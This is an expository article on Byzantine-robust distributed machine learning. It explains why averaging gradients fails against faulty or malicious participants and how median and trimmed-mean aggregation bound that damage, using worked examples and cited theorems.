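# Byzantine adversaries in machine learning: why averaging fails and what median-type defences achieve

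## What is a Byzantine participant in machine learning?

Distributed machine learning means training one model on many computers at once. Each computer processes its own share of the data and sends its result to a central server, which combines the results and adjusts the model. Engineers split the work mostly for speed, but sometimes for privacy. In federated learning, a scheme from researchers at Google, the training data stay on people's own devices and only the computed updates go to the server. In both cases, the server depends on contributions it cannot check directly. A Byzantine participant is a contributor that may send anything, may know everything the others send, and may collude with other Byzantine participants.

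The usual way to combine contributions is to average them, but one Byzantine participant can move an average to any value. Researchers have therefore proposed rules based on the median, which follow the middle of the received values and bound the influence of extreme ones. The guarantees of these rules depend on exact assumptions about who misbehaves and how, which come from the older subjects of fault-tolerant computing and robust statistics.

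### One round of training

A model is a list of d numbers, called its parameters, and training searches for values that make the model's error small. The gradient is the vector that gives the rate at which the error changes with each parameter. Gradient descent computes this vector, moves the parameters a short step in the opposite direction, and repeats. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all the data at every step, so most systems use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a few randomly drawn examples. The estimate is right on average, but it has a variance, written σ² here, that shrinks when a participant averages over more examples.

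Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, set out the distributed version with one server and n participants. Round t goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to all n participants.
2. Each honest participant draws examples from its data, estimates the gradient at xₜ and sends the estimate back. A Byzantine participant sends any vector it chooses.
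3. The server feeds the n received vectors V₁, …, Vₙ into an aggregation rule F, which returns a single vector.
4. The server updates the model: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γₜ · F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where γₜ, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

In ordinary training F is the average. The rounds are synchronous, so the server waits a known time for replies. If a participant's reply doesn't arrive, the server in this scheme uses a vector of zeros instead, so staying silent has the same effect as sending zeros.

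### From generals to gradients

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. Lamport later explained that he thought a story would be the best way to draw attention to the problem. The generals were Albanian until Jack Goldberg pointed out that Albanians living outside Albania might object.

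The story describes a kind of failure that designers had tended to overlook. A computer that crashes stops responding, which the others can detect by waiting out a time limit. A computer with a Byzantine fault keeps responding, but its responses are wrong and may differ between recipients. This can happen without malice. In one example from the 1982 paper, a failing component puts a borderline voltage on a shared wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1.

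The best-known result about such faults comes from conflicting messages. Suppose a commander sends an order to two lieutenants. Loyal lieutenants must act alike, and they must obey the order if the commander is loyal. Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports that the commander said "retreat". Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Because the commander may be loyal, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. By the same reasoning, a loyal Lieutenant 2 who hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat, so a treacherous commander can make two loyal lieutenants act differently. Lamport and colleagues extend the argument to larger armies by letting each of the three generals simulate up to a third of the army, which shows that agreement with f traitors needs at least 3f + 1 generals. Unforgeable signatures remove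 this limit, because Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order, and two conflicting orders signed by the commander show that the commander is a traitor.

When a trusted server makes all the decisions, the participants need not agree among themselves. Each one sends its vector only to the server, so it cannot send conflicting versions to different recipients. The honest participants must still outnumber the Byzantine ones (f < n/2). At f = n/2 no rule can work in general, because if half of the participants send gradients that lead to one model and the other half send gradients that lead to another, either half could be the honest one and the server cannot tell which. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) assumes f < n/2 throughout because the error can otherwise be arbitrarily large.

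Both limits appear in *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019), which copies the server onto several machines instead of assuming it can be trusted. The system needs four servers to tolerate one Byzantine server, but only seven workers to tolerate three Byzantine workers.

The classical remedy, in which several processors compute the same result and take a majority vote, does not suit SGD. The vote works only if all honest processors produce identical outputs, and in SGD each draws its own random examples. Blanchard and colleagues consider two ways of making voting work. The machines could agree on one sample of data and all compute the same update from it, but then every machine repeats the same heavy calculation, which defeats the purpose of distributing it. Or they could agree on the update itself, but then none of them can tell whether the proposed update came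 from real data. So the server has to combine updates that differ even when every machine is honest. Lamport and colleagues had already listed the median among the voting functions their algorithms could use. They observed that when a working input unit gives slightly different readings to different processors, the median keeps the result within the range of those readings.

### What the adversary can and cannot do

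In the standard model, an adversary controls f of the n participants, a fraction ε = f/n, and these participants stay the same throughout training. The server is not told which participants they are, but it is usually given f or an upper limit on it. Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, suggest estimating it from a system's record of past failures.

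In the model of Chen and colleagues, the adversary has complete knowledge, including the data on every machine, the programs that the participants and server run, and even the random bits that the server draws. The server therefore can't defend itself by averaging a random subset of the vectors, since the adversary knows in advance which subset the server will choose. The Byzantine participants also follow a common plan, and they may choose their vectors after seeing the honest vectors from the same round.

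A Byzantine participant cannot alter the server, change honest messages, or send messages in an honest participant's name. Enforcing the limits on messages takes extra mechanisms in practice. *Giskard* (2026), a protocol for private and robust aggregation, assumes a public-key infrastructure that authenticates every channel. Without some such check, a single attacker could pose as hundreds of participants, and a bound on f would offer little protection.

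The assumption that the set of Byzantine participants stays fixed is mostly a convention. Chen and colleagues let the adversary pick a new set in every round. Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, point out that most work still assumes a constant set, even though phones join and leave training, hardware fails intermittently, and a software update can open or close a security hole. They also cite a proof that training cannot converge if the Byzantine identities change in every round. This is compatible with the result of Chen and colleagues, which guarantees only that the error falls to a floor that depends on the amount of data.

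A Byzantine participant need not be malicious. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard et al., 2017) lists software bugs, network delays and biases in local datasets as causes, alongside attackers. Faulty hardware is another cause. Biased data, however, do not always make a participant Byzantine. A hospital with unusual patients may follow the protocol exactly and still send gradients unlike everyone else's. That hospital is honest under the definition used here, but the server receives only vectors and may be unable to distinguish it from a participant with corrupt records.

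### Contaminated samples and poisoned data

Statisticians had a milder version of the problem two decades before the generals. In 1964 Huber, in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, studied observations drawn from the mixture

F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH,

where Φ is the standard bell curve and H is an unknown distribution. Each observation is good with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from H, which stands for gross errors such as a misread instrument. Someone hostile may have designed H, but the bad values are still independent random draws, and they cannot react to the good ones.

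*The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) contrasts this with strong contamination, in which an adversary inspects all n samples and then replaces any εn of them. The adversary can therefore choose which good points to remove as well as which bad values to add. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines an intermediate case, the oblivious adversary, which must commit to its changes before seeing the data but need not draw the bad values independently.

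A round of Byzantine training falls between Huber's model and strong contamination in a different way. The adversary sees the honest vectors before choosing its own, but it cannot delete the most informative ones, because the f participants it controls were fixed beforehand. Unlike the adversary in any of the statistical models, it can also influence later honest gradients, since what it sends in one round affects the parameters at which honest participants compute their gradients in the next. Chen and colleagues describe the resulting dependence between rounds as a key difficulty of their analysis.

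*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems, calls even Huber's model "quite pessimistic", because with a constant ε no estimator can bring its error to zero, however large the sample. Two bell curves whose centres differ by a small amount of order ε overlap almost entirely, and H can fill in the difference so that both produce exactly the same distribution of data. No amount of data can then tell them apart, so every robust method has an error floor that grows with ε.

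Data poisoning is a more restricted attack, in which a participant runs the prescribed algorithm correctly on corrupted examples, such as images with false labels. It therefore sends a correctly computed gradient of false data. A Byzantine participant could send that same gradient, so poisoning is a special case of Byzantine behaviour. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) identify two limits on the poisoning attacker. The gradient can be no larger than the error function permits for any example, and the attacker must commit to the poisoned dataset before training starts.

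They prove that the difference matters with a construction that can be illustrated with ten participants, four of them Byzantine (n = 10, f = 4). The model has one parameter. Three honest participants hold data whose gradient is always +1 and three hold data whose gradient is always −1, so the honest average is 0. The server averages whichever six of the ten values have the smallest variance. If all four Byzantine participants send about 2.06, those six are the four Byzantine values and two of the +1s, and the server's rule returns about 1.71 in every round. Suppose one example held by a +1 participant is changed so that its gradient is 0. The Byzantine participants see the traffic, detect the change and switch to an enormous number. The rule discards their values and the output drops to almost exactly the honest average, so a single honest example determines whether training goes badly wrong.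 A poisoner could not produce the Byzantine values, because no example has a gradient above 1, and could not react to the change, because its dataset is chosen in advance.

This sensitivity to single examples matters for generalization, the model's performance on data it has not seen. For convex (bowl-shaped) error functions, Boudou and colleagues show that poisoning adds instability of order f/(n − f). Byzantine participants add the larger amount √(f/(n − f)) when f is between a third of n and a little under half. Below a third, the paper gives an upper bound of that size for Byzantine participants but no strong lower bound, so it is still unproved that they add more instability than poisoning in that range.

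### Why assume the worst?

Lamport and colleagues conceded that protection against arbitrary faults takes substantial resources, and that the only way to reduce them is to assume something about how components fail. They argued that systems needing extremely high reliability cannot rely on such assumptions. The same argument applies to learning systems, because a theorem that holds for every possible message also covers bugs that no one foresaw and remains true when attackers find a new method.

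One objection is that no real participant resembles this adversary. A phone in a federated system has access to its own data and the current model, and little else. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026), a thesis that develops Byzantine-robust methods, criticises "overly pessimistic guarantees" that often force very conservative learning rates. It proposes studying attackers with delayed information or a limited ability to collude.

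Farhadkhani and colleagues asked whether a Byzantine defence is overkill if poisoning is the only real danger. They proved that when f of n participants are poisoned, no first-order method (one that works from gradients) can in general get its training error below the order of (f/n) · ζ²/μ, where ζ² bounds how much honest participants' gradients differ from one another and μ describes how steeply the error rises away from its minimum. They then showed that a trimmed mean combined with momentum (a running average of each participant's past gradients) reaches the same order against fully Byzantine participants. The proof requires bounded σ² and ζ², and smooth error functions that satisfy a condition somewhat weaker than strong convexity. Under these conditions, defending against the stronger adversary does not worsen the order of the final training error.

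*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the same group, goes further for personalized federated learning, where each participant trains its own model with help from the others. It shows that if such a system reliably learns from honest data, an attacker can reproduce the effect of any gradient attack by supplying suitable false data.

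The generalization gap found by Boudou and colleagues does not overturn this, though it partly supports the objection. They analysed the same aggregation rule under both threats, and it does better against poisoners without modification. A designer who expects only poisoning can keep the Byzantine defence, but should expect the worst-case theorem to overstate the harm. The complaint about learning rates is harder to answer, because there the pessimism affects training even when nobody attacks the system.

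## Why does one bad input ruin an average?

Averaging is the default because it works well when everyone is honest. If n participants send independent estimates of the same gradient, each with variance σ², the average has variance σ²/n, so averaging a hundred estimates reduces the standard deviation to a tenth of that of a single estimate. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, note that averaging is provably optimal when no worker misbehaves and all replies arrive on time, but that a single malicious machine can break it. Both the strength and the weakness arise because changing one input always moves the average by 1/n of the change, however large the change is.

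### One participant can choose the output

Blanchard and colleagues proved this for all linear rules, which multiply each received vector by a fixed weight and add up the results:

F(V₁, …, Vₙ) = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ.

The ordinary average has every weight equal to 1/n. Their lemma states that if the weights are all non-zero, one Byzantine participant can make F equal any vector U it likes. To prove it, let participant n be the Byzantine one and let it send

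Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ.

The server multiplies this vector by λₙ and adds it to the honest terms. The honest terms cancel, leaving U. Only the division by λₙ could fail, which is why the lemma needs non-zero weights.

Suppose nine participants report 1 and the tenth wants the average to be −5. Ten values with an average of −5 must add up to −50. The honest values add up to 9, so the tenth participant sends −59. A server that distrusts this participant might give it a weight of only 0.01 and give the others 0.11 each, but the participant can then send −599 and the output is again −5. If its weight is smaller, the participant has to send a number of larger magnitude, which is no harder.

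The proof assumes the attacker knows the honest vectors exactly, but the attack doesn't require this. If the honest values in the example average 1.2 instead of 1, sending −59 still does nearly the same damage, bringing the overall average to −4.82. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only an estimate of the gradient to attack an average, and can compute one with no more work per round than the server does.

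In training, an attacker who controls the average also controls the next model. Since the server subtracts γₜ · F from the parameters, an attacker who wants them to equal some vector x* can choose U = (xₜ − x*)/γₜ and reach x* in a single round. Honest gradients pull the model back in later rounds, so the attacker must either repeat the attack or save it for the last round. Stopping or reversing training takes smaller numbers. In the example, sending −9 makes the average zero, which halts training, and sending anything below −9 moves the model in the wrong direction.

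Blanchard and colleagues remark that the server could cancel the attack by setting λₙ to zero if it could detect which participant is Byzantine. Neither weighting participants by the amount of data they hold nor taking a running average over past rounds helps, because both rules are still linear. To avoid the lemma's conclusion, the server must treat each vector in a way that depends on the vectors it has received.

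### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure this kind of fragility by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the inputs that someone must replace to push an estimate arbitrarily far. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, illustrate it with five measurements of a length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Their mean is 6.29. If someone misplaces a decimal point and records 6.31 as 63.1, the mean jumps to 17.65, while the median stays at 6.28. A larger error in that one measurement could move the mean arbitrarily far. The mean of n inputs therefore has a breakdown point of 1/n, while the median's is about one half.

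The mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which falls towards zero as n grows, so recruiting more honest participants lowers it. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) gives 1/(n + 1) instead, because there the bad value is added to n good ones rather than replacing one of them. In Byzantine training, n already includes the Byzantine participants, so 1/n applies.

A high breakdown point does not by itself make a rule good. A server that ignores its inputs and always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1, but it learns nothing. Comparisons therefore usually cover only rules for which adding the same constant to every input adds that constant to the output. Among these rules, the highest possible breakdown point is one half, which the median achieves.

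The breakdown point also leaves out harm that is limited but still serious. Suppose that no value can lie outside the range from −10 to 10. No one can then push an average arbitrarily far, but if nine participants report 1 and the tenth sends −10, the average is −0.1 and training goes backwards. (A server can impose such a range by shrinking oversized vectors, a step called clipping, which already makes the rule non-linear.)

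### Adversaries, faults and heavy-tailed noise

Byzantine participants are only one source of extreme inputs. Some participants may randomly send wild values because of faults, which is Huber's model with a heavy-tailed distribution for the gross errors. Or every participant may be honest but the gradients have heavy-tailed noise, because a few training examples produce far larger gradients than the rest. These cases harm an average in different ways and a server should respond to them differently, although people often call all of them "outliers" or "heavy tails".

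The Cauchy distribution is the standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution. If you stand one metre from an endless wall and kick a ball towards it at a random angle, the point where the ball hits the wall has a Cauchy distribution. Half of all kicks land within a metre of the point nearest you, but about 6% land more than 10 metres away and 0.6% more than 100. These extremes are so common that the distribution has no mean and no finite variance, although it has an obvious centre.

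The average of n Cauchy draws is exactly as spread out as one draw. The proof uses the characteristic function, the expected value of e^(itX) for each number t, which determines the distribution of X completely. For a standard Cauchy variable it is e^(−|t|). Dividing a draw by n changes this to e^(−|t|/n), and adding independent variables multiplies their characteristic functions. The average of n draws therefore has the characteristic function

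(e^(−|t|/n))ⁿ = e^(−|t|),

which is the one we started with. Small errors do cancel as n grows, but the largest of n draws also grows roughly in proportion to n, so after division by n it still contributes an error of about the same size. If honest gradients had Cauchy noise, a million participants would estimate the centre no better than one, without any adversary.

Suppose that only a tenth of the participants have Cauchy errors and the rest are almost exactly right. By the same calculation, the error of the average behaves like a Cauchy draw multiplied by 0.1. It is smaller than 0.1 in half of all rounds, but larger than 1 in about 6% of them and larger than 60 in about one in a thousand. Adding participants does not improve these figures as long as a tenth of them are faulty.

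A Byzantine participant does more harm than a random fault because it can choose its error in every round and push the average in the same direction every time. A server can deal with both by discounting values far from the rest, since these carry no information about the honest gradient. Heavy-tailed honest noise is harder to handle because its extreme values may be part of what the server wants to measure. If an honest value is 0 with probability 0.99 and 100 with probability 0.01, its mean is 1, and a server that throws away every 100 as an error will return 0. Catoni (2010), in *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance*, separates his problem from that of robust statistics for this reason. He wants to estimate the mean itself, whereas robust statistics may substitute another centre, which can differ from the mean when the distribution is skewed.

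### When the variance is finite

Cauchy noise is an extreme assumption, and most theorems about SGD assume that honest gradients have a finite variance σ². The average then does converge to the true mean, but it can still be much less reliable than under a bell curve. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the probability that the average misses by more than t at σ²/(nt²). If we allow a failure probability of δ and solve for t, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ the error is no larger than

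σ/√(nδ).

For bell-curve noise the corresponding bound is

σ√(2 ln(1/δ)/n).

Both bounds shrink at the same rate as n grows, but the one for general noise rises much faster as δ falls. With n = 100 and δ = 0.001, the bound is about 3.2σ for general noise and 0.37σ for bell-curve noise. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) call the mean's dependence on δ "exponentially worse" in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions*.

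Catoni proved that, in the worst case, the average does almost no better than Chebyshev's inequality guarantees. For any n, and any δ up to about 0.37, there is a distribution with variance σ² for which the average misses the true mean by almost σ/√(nδ) with probability at least δ. With n = 100 and δ = 0.001, his lower bound is within 0.2% of Chebyshev's upper bound.

A simple distribution can behave this badly. Suppose each honest value is zero except for one time in 100,000, when it is about 316σ or −316σ with equal chance. The variance is σ², as required. Among 100 participants, the chance that one of them draws an extreme value is about one in a thousand, and when that happens the average moves by about 3.16σ, just as it would if a Byzantine participant had sent that value.

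Training repeats the estimate many times, so with a failure probability of one in a thousand per round, we should expect about ten failures over 10,000 rounds. The simplest way to guarantee a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 averages misses its bound is to set δ to one in a million for each round. With 100 participants, the bound for general noise is then 100σ, compared with 0.53σ for a bell curve.

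These are worst cases, and the bad distribution changes with n and δ. For any fixed distribution with finite variance, the average behaves as it would under a bell curve once n is large enough. Catoni suggests this may be why the weakness went unnoticed for so long. The expected squared error, the usual measure of accuracy, doesn't reveal the weakness either, because it equals σ²/n for every distribution with variance σ². Catoni also shows that if the fourth moment of the noise is limited, the average behaves as it would under a bell curve for failure probabilities above roughly 1/n, though not for smaller ones.

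So the average can be a good estimator. For bell-curve data, Catoni recalls a proof that no other estimator has smaller deviations in the worst case. But when all we know about the data is that its variance is finite, a server can do better than averaging. Lugosi and Mendelson describe estimators, such as the median of several group averages, that still come within a constant factor of the bell-curve bound.

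### Why not delete the outliers and average the rest?

In the example with ten participants, −59 stands out clearly enough that the server could delete it. The usual rule flags any value more than three standard deviations from the mean. *Robust estimators*, a section of an online statistics text, explains that a bell curve produces such a value only about once in 371 draws. But the server does not know the true mean and standard deviation, and if it estimates them from the received values, the outliers affect the cutoff meant to catch them.

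With the nine 1s and the −59, the mean is −5 and the standard deviation is about 19. The −59 is 54 below the mean, or only 2.85 standard deviations, so the server keeps it. Sending −59 million would give the same 2.85, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the false value's distance from the mean. Rousseeuw and Hubert show the same effect in their length measurements, where the mistaken 63.1 lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean. In the correct data, the largest distance from the mean was 1.41 standard deviations.

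More participants would let the server catch a single liar, but not a group. Suppose a fraction ε of the participants all send the same value, at a distance D from the honest average. They drag the overall average towards themselves by εD, so they end up (1 − ε)D away from it. They also raise the standard deviation to at least √(ε(1 − ε)) · D. Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives at most

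√((1 − ε)/ε),

and D has dropped out. When ε is 0.1 this equals 3, and it falls as ε rises. So if a tenth or more of the participants agree on one value, the three-standard-deviation rule never deletes it, however absurd it is. Ten colluders among a hundred can all send minus a billion.

Statisticians call this masking, because outliers hide themselves or one another. It can also happen when the bad values differ, since one enormous value may inflate the standard deviation so much that a moderately bad one looks normal. Deleting the enormous value and repeating the test will sometimes expose the other, but repeating it doesn't help against a group that passes the first test. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) traces the problem to work by Hampel in 1974 and describes Atkinson's 1986 remedy, which is to fit the data with a method that resists outliers and only then check which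 points lie far from the fit.

Masking affects fitted models as well as averages. Rousseeuw and Hubert describe a cluster of 47 stars, most of which lie along an upward-sloping band when brightness is plotted against temperature. Four giant stars pull the ordinary least-squares line so far that it slopes downward. The giants then lie no further from the line than some of the ordinary stars do, so checking distances from the line would not reveal them. The giants' measurements are correct, but they come from a different population, as an honest participant's unusual data might.

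The same paper then uses robust estimates, replacing the mean with the median and the standard deviation with a scale based on the median distance from the median. The mistaken length now scores about 1,278, far above the cutoff of 2.5. Deletion therefore works for single numbers, but the server needs a robust centre before it can delete anything. The protection comes from the median, though averaging the remaining values may improve on it as an estimate of the centre.

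Deleting outliers before averaging is harder to make robust for vectors than for single numbers. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, found that various methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest have breakdown points of at most 1/(d + 1) in d dimensions. This limit is no obstacle for a single number, where it is 1/2, but with 99 parameters it falls to 1/100.

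### A non-linear rule can still fail

Deleting values that fail a test is a non-linear operation, so masking already shows that a non-linear rule is not necessarily robust. Blanchard and colleagues give another example. The average is the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to the received vectors, but it may lie far from all of them. A server could instead choose the received vector with the smallest such sum, which is the one nearest the average. This rule withstands one Byzantine participant, because a vector far enough away to shift the average substantially is too far from the average to be chosen.

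Two Byzantine participants can together defeat a rule that selects the submitted value with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Suppose eight honest participants send 1 and the Byzantine pair sends −53 and −5. The ten values add up to −50, so their average is −5, the same as one of the Byzantine values. The sum of squared distances is 2,592 from −5 and 2,952 from an honest 1, so the server picks −5. By making the −53 more extreme and adjusting the other value to match the new average, the pair can get any value selected.

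If the server adds up plain distances instead of squared ones, the honest 1 scores 60 and the −5 scores 96, so the attack fails. For single numbers, minimising the sum of plain distances gives a median. The server could also defeat the attack by dropping the two largest and two smallest values and averaging the remaining six, all of which are 1. The lemma rules out the average and every other linear rule, but it gives no reason to prefer the median to trimming or any other rule that limits the influence of a colluding minority.

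## How do the median and the trimmed mean limit a bad minority?

The median and the trimmed mean both begin by sorting the received values, so a value that is already extreme gains nothing by becoming more extreme. To find the median of n numbers, the server returns the middle one, or the average of the middle two if n is even. For a trimmed mean, it drops the k smallest and the k largest values and averages the other n − 2k. *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) sets k = f and writes the result as

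TM(v₁, …, vₙ) = (v₍f+1₎ + … + v₍n−f₎) / (n − 2f),

where v₍i₎ is the i-th smallest value. Setting k = 0 gives the ordinary average, and the largest possible k gives the median.

### Why the output stays among the honest values

Suppose n is odd and fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine. At least (n + 1)/2 of the received values are less than or equal to the median, and at most (n − 1)/2 are Byzantine, so at least one honest value is less than or equal to the median. By the same argument, at least one honest value is greater than or equal to it. The median therefore lies between two honest values, whatever the Byzantine participants send and however much they know. If n is even, each of the two middle values lies between two honest values for the same reason, and so does their average.

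When the minority is small, the median stays well inside the honest range. For example, if two of eleven participants are Byzantine, the median of the nine honest values is the fifth smallest. If both Byzantine participants send enormous positive numbers, the server returns the sixth-smallest honest value, and if both send enormous negative numbers, it returns the fourth. They can therefore move the result by at most one place in the honest order. Five Byzantine participants can move it as far as the largest of the six honest values, but no further. Six can occupy the middle position and choose the output.

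For the trimmed mean, the server must drop at least f values from each end (k ≥ f). A Byzantine value larger than every honest value is then one of the f largest, so the server drops it, and the same happens at the lower end. *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression* (2026) uses this to show that no limit on the size of Byzantine values is needed, because any that survive trimming lie between the smallest and largest honest values. The average of the surviving values therefore lies in that range too.

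*Byzantine-Robust Sparse Regression with Missing Covariates* (2026) gives a tighter bound. Let M be the largest distance between an honest value and the honest average. The trimmed mean then differs from the honest average by at most

3k/(n − 2k) · M.

We can prove this by measuring every value from the honest average, so that the honest values add up to zero. If r Byzantine values survive, the 2k values the server dropped include f − r Byzantine ones and 2k − f + r honest ones. The surviving honest values add up to minus the sum of the dropped honest values, which is at most (2k − f + r)M in size. The r surviving Byzantine values lie within the honest range, so they add at most rM. The total is therefore at most (2k − f + 2r)M, which is at most 3kM because r ≤ f ≤ k. Dividing by the n − 2k survivors gives the bound.

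With 40 participants and k = 2, the bound is M/6. The bound is informative only when k is less than a fifth of n, because beyond that it exceeds M, and a trimmed mean inside the honest range is already within M of the honest average.

The trimmed mean loses its guarantee if the server chooses too small a k. Suppose two of ten participants are Byzantine, k = 1, and both send minus eight million. The server drops one of these values, averages the other with seven honest values, and returns about minus one million. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves that no finite bound can hold when the server underestimates f, the number of Byzantine participants.

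Overestimating f is safer but has a cost. The same paper measures robustness by a coefficient κ, defined so that the squared distance between the output and the average of any n − f inputs is at most κ times the average squared distance of those inputs from their own average. For the trimmed mean,

κ = 6f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)),

where f is the number of Byzantine participants that the server prepares for. With 40 participants, preparing for two keeps the output within 0.59 standard deviations of the honest average. Preparing for eight raises this bound to 1.63. The median does not require an estimate of f.

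### Working coordinate by coordinate

Gradients are vectors, and the simplest way to extend these rules to vectors is to apply them to each coordinate separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the median of the n values it has received for each of the d parameters. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean works the same way, so the server may drop a participant's value in one coordinate and keep it in the next.

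Each coordinate of the output lies within the range of honest values for that coordinate, but the output as a whole may resemble none of the honest vectors. If three honest participants send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), which is not a weighted average of the three vectors because the coordinates of any such average add up to 1.

The coefficient κ is the same for vectors as for numbers. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) proves this by adding up the inequalities for the d coordinates, which works because a squared distance is a sum over coordinates. But κ multiplies the spread of the honest vectors, which is also a sum over coordinates, so the permitted error can still grow with d.

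Working on each coordinate separately also protects against a kind of corruption that the usual definition of a Byzantine participant leaves out. In *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD*, Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018) consider attackers who alter individual numbers on the network. In their example, five participants send gradients with eight coordinates, and two of the five values in each coordinate are false. The false values may come from different participants in each coordinate, so all five vectors may contain some. The coordinate-wise median still has an honest majority in every coordinate, but any rule that returns one of the received vectors can fail because there may be no clean vector to return.

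Xie and colleagues also point out that the coordinate-wise median is fast to compute. A selection algorithm finds the median of n numbers in time proportional to n on average, so finding the median for all d coordinates takes time proportional to nd, as averaging does.

Their convergence guarantee is weak, though. It applies only while the true gradient is longer than σ√(n − f), so adding honest participants makes the condition harder to meet. With 20 participants, six of them Byzantine, the true gradient must be at least 3.7 times as long as the typical error of a single honest gradient. A useful theorem should show that more honest participants make the result more accurate.

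### How far can a minority still push?

Staying within the honest range does not make the error small, because the range may be wide. To do the most damage to a median, the Byzantine participants should put all their values on the same side. Suppose the honest values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, n is large, and a fraction ε of the values lie above the median. Half of all values must lie below the median m, and all of those are honest, so

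(1 − ε) · Φ(m/σ) = 1/2,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is less than x. The median therefore moves from the middle of the honest values to their quantile 1/(2(1 − ε)). Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, a set of lecture slides, derives this as the median's largest possible bias.

The worst attack on a trimmed mean is to send values so large that the server drops them all. It then also drops an equal number of honest values from the lower end, and the average of what remains is too high. For bell-curve data, the two rules have these worst-case biases:

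| Byzantine fraction ε | Median | Trimmed mean, dropping a fraction ε from each end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.07σ | 0.11σ |
| 0.1 | 0.14σ | 0.21σ |
| 0.2 | 0.32σ | 0.42σ |
| 0.4 | 0.97σ | 1.09σ |

For small ε, the median's bias is about 1.25εσ. It does not depend on how far above the median the false values lie, so an attacker can cause the same bias with values that look ordinary.

Huber proved in 1964 that no rule that shifts along with its data has a smaller worst-case bias than the median. This is because contamination can make two different centres produce identical data, which is also why every robust method has an error floor. Centres at +m and −m are just close enough to do so. If we draw a bell curve at each, scale both by 1 − ε, and take the higher of the two at every point, the area under the resulting curve is 2(1 − ε)Φ(m/σ), which equals 1. The curve is therefore a probability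 distribution that either centre could have produced, and for one of them the server must be wrong by at least m.

*Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (Adrover and Ruiz, 2025) argues that this worst-case bias describes a rule more accurately than its breakdown point does. For instance, the median has not broken down at ε = 0.4, but it can be wrong by almost a full standard deviation.

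A limited number of participants also introduces sampling error. According to *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024), the median's squared error on bell-curve data is of order σ²(1/n + ε²) when ε is below 1/5, which is the best possible order. Closer to one half, its error is at most of order σ√(ln(en/(n − 2f))), where e is about 2.718, and this bound grows slowly. If 500 of 1,001 participants are Byzantine, they can move the median to the largest of the 501 honest values, which for a bell curve is typically only about 3σ from the centre. If the honest values were heavy-tailed, it could be much further away.

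### The price on clean data

Robust rules use good data less efficiently than the average does. Loh calculates this from the influence function, which measures how much a small amount of data at a point x would move the estimate. For the mean, the influence is x minus the centre, which grows without limit. For the median, the size of the influence is the same at every x and equals one divided by twice the density of the data at the median. The variance of the estimate is the average squared influence divided by the number of data points. On clean, normally distributed data, the median's variance is π/2 ≈ 1.57 times the mean's, so a server that uses the median needs about 57% more participants for the same accuracy.

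The comparison changes if a tenth of the values come from a bell curve with ten times the standard deviation. The mean's variance rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9, in units of σ²/n. The wide draws are thinly spread, so the density at the centre falls only to 0.9 + 0.1/10 = 0.91 of its former value. The median's variance rises to 1.57/0.91², or about 1.9. The same method gives figures for a trimmed mean:

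| Rule | Clean bell curve | 10% of draws ten times as wide |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 10.9 |
| Median | 1.57 | 1.90 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping 10% from each end | 1.06 | 1.45 |

The wide draws here are random and symmetric, like faults or honest noise, and the trimmed mean does better against them than the median. The median has the smaller bias against a minority that pushes in one direction. Only the variance shrinks as n grows, so for bell-curve data with enough participants, the median is the better choice against a coordinated attack. With only a few participants, the trimmed mean's lower variance may matter more.

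### What accuracy can training reach?

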